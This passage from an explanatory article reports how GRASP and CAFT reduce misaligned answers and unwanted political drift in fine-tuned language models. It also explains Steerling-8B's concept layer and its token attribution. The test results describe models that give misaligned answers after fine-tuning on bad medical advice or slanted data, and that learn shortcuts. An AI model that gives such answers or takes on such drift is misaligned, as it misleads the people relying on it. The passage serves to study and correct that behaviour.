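| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP eliminated the misaligned answers without anyone labelling the concept. It learned the task more slowly than ordinary fine-tuning, which had only about two passes, and it also requires the first fine-tuning run to find the direction. The test was narrow, with only eight questions, and the difference between 0.5% and 0% is about four answers.

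The other tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the medical training style as closely as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions reduced misaligned answers only to 1.3%, but the model followed the style more closely.

In the third test, the training data were financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, and the unwanted effect was a shift to the right on other political topics. The score for right-leaning answers was 0.34 before fine-tuning, 0.47 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 with GRASP. The quality of the financial advice, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 1.69, 0.77 and 0.99 respectively. GRASP did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures, but the original model did better than either.

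### Steerling-8B

CAFT and GRASP have to find a concept inside a network that developed its own internal features. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, instead has a layer of named concepts from the start of training. Madsen and colleagues place this layer just before the output. For each token, the network below it produces a vector h, which the layer splits into three parts:

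h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here Kᵢ is the direction of a known concept, such as a topic or a tone, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how active it is. The second sum represents a larger set of unnamed concepts in the same way, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The score for a possible output token y is h · W_y, where W_y is a fixed vector for that token, so the score splits into the same parts. Suppose the concept "football" has an activity of 0.8, and the dot product of its direction and W_y for the word "goal" is 2.5. It contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the score. If the unnamed concepts add 0.5 and the residual adds 0.3, the total is 2.8. Halving the activity of "football" lowers the score to 1.8.

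The split is exact by definition because ε makes up any difference, so it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless and the output came entirely from the residual. Training therefore randomly drops parts of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it, and further loss terms tie the known concepts to labels. The split also covers only the last step. How the earlier layers arrive at an activity of 0.8 for "football" is as hard to interpret as in any other transformer.

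The labels come from an automatic pipeline with a vocabulary of more than 33,000 concepts. It labels short passages, typically of about 150 tokens, and does not say which token expresses a concept. If kₜ is the activity of a concept at token t, the model's probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage is

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

Token activities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 combine to 0.84. One active token is enough to satisfy the label, so nobody has to choose the right set of tokens.

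Steerling-8B is also trained to restore text in which a special mask token has replaced a random share of the tokens. An input token's attribution is the amount the output score falls when that token is masked. Because training included masked text, this method meets Madsen and colleagues' validity condition for faithful attribution. Masking one token at a time can still miss reliance on repeated information. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, masking only one leaves the output score unchanged, so both words get an attribution of 0.

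This training does not specify which concepts the model should rely on. The concept labels train Steerling-8B to recognise football in a passage, whether or not football should influence the next word, so it can learn shortcuts like any other model. The intended benefit is that, after training, a developer who finds an unwanted concept contributing to an output can reduce that concept's influence without retraining the model.

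The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased. The finished model, Steerling-8B, had benchmark scores within about 10% of the average for openly available models of similar size trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

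The Guide Labs model is less capable than the models it was compared with, since its scores were lower. Some of the gap may be due to its smaller training budget, but the models also differ in data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The runs with and without the layer are better evidence that it lowers performance only slightly. Guide Labs built the model and made both comparisons itself.

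The design gives firmer support to the claim that the model is easier to correct, because the effect of an edit on the next token's score is known in advance. Whether the edit corrects the behaviour depends on what the concept contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Turning down that concept would change both, even though its label refers only to sports.

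The concept layer could improve a model by making it rely on more suitable inputs or make fewer errors when a shortcut fails. Testing this would require a comparison on shifted data between models trained with and without the layer, before and after someone edits the concepts. Similar benchmark scores and an exact list of contributions are not enough to establish it.
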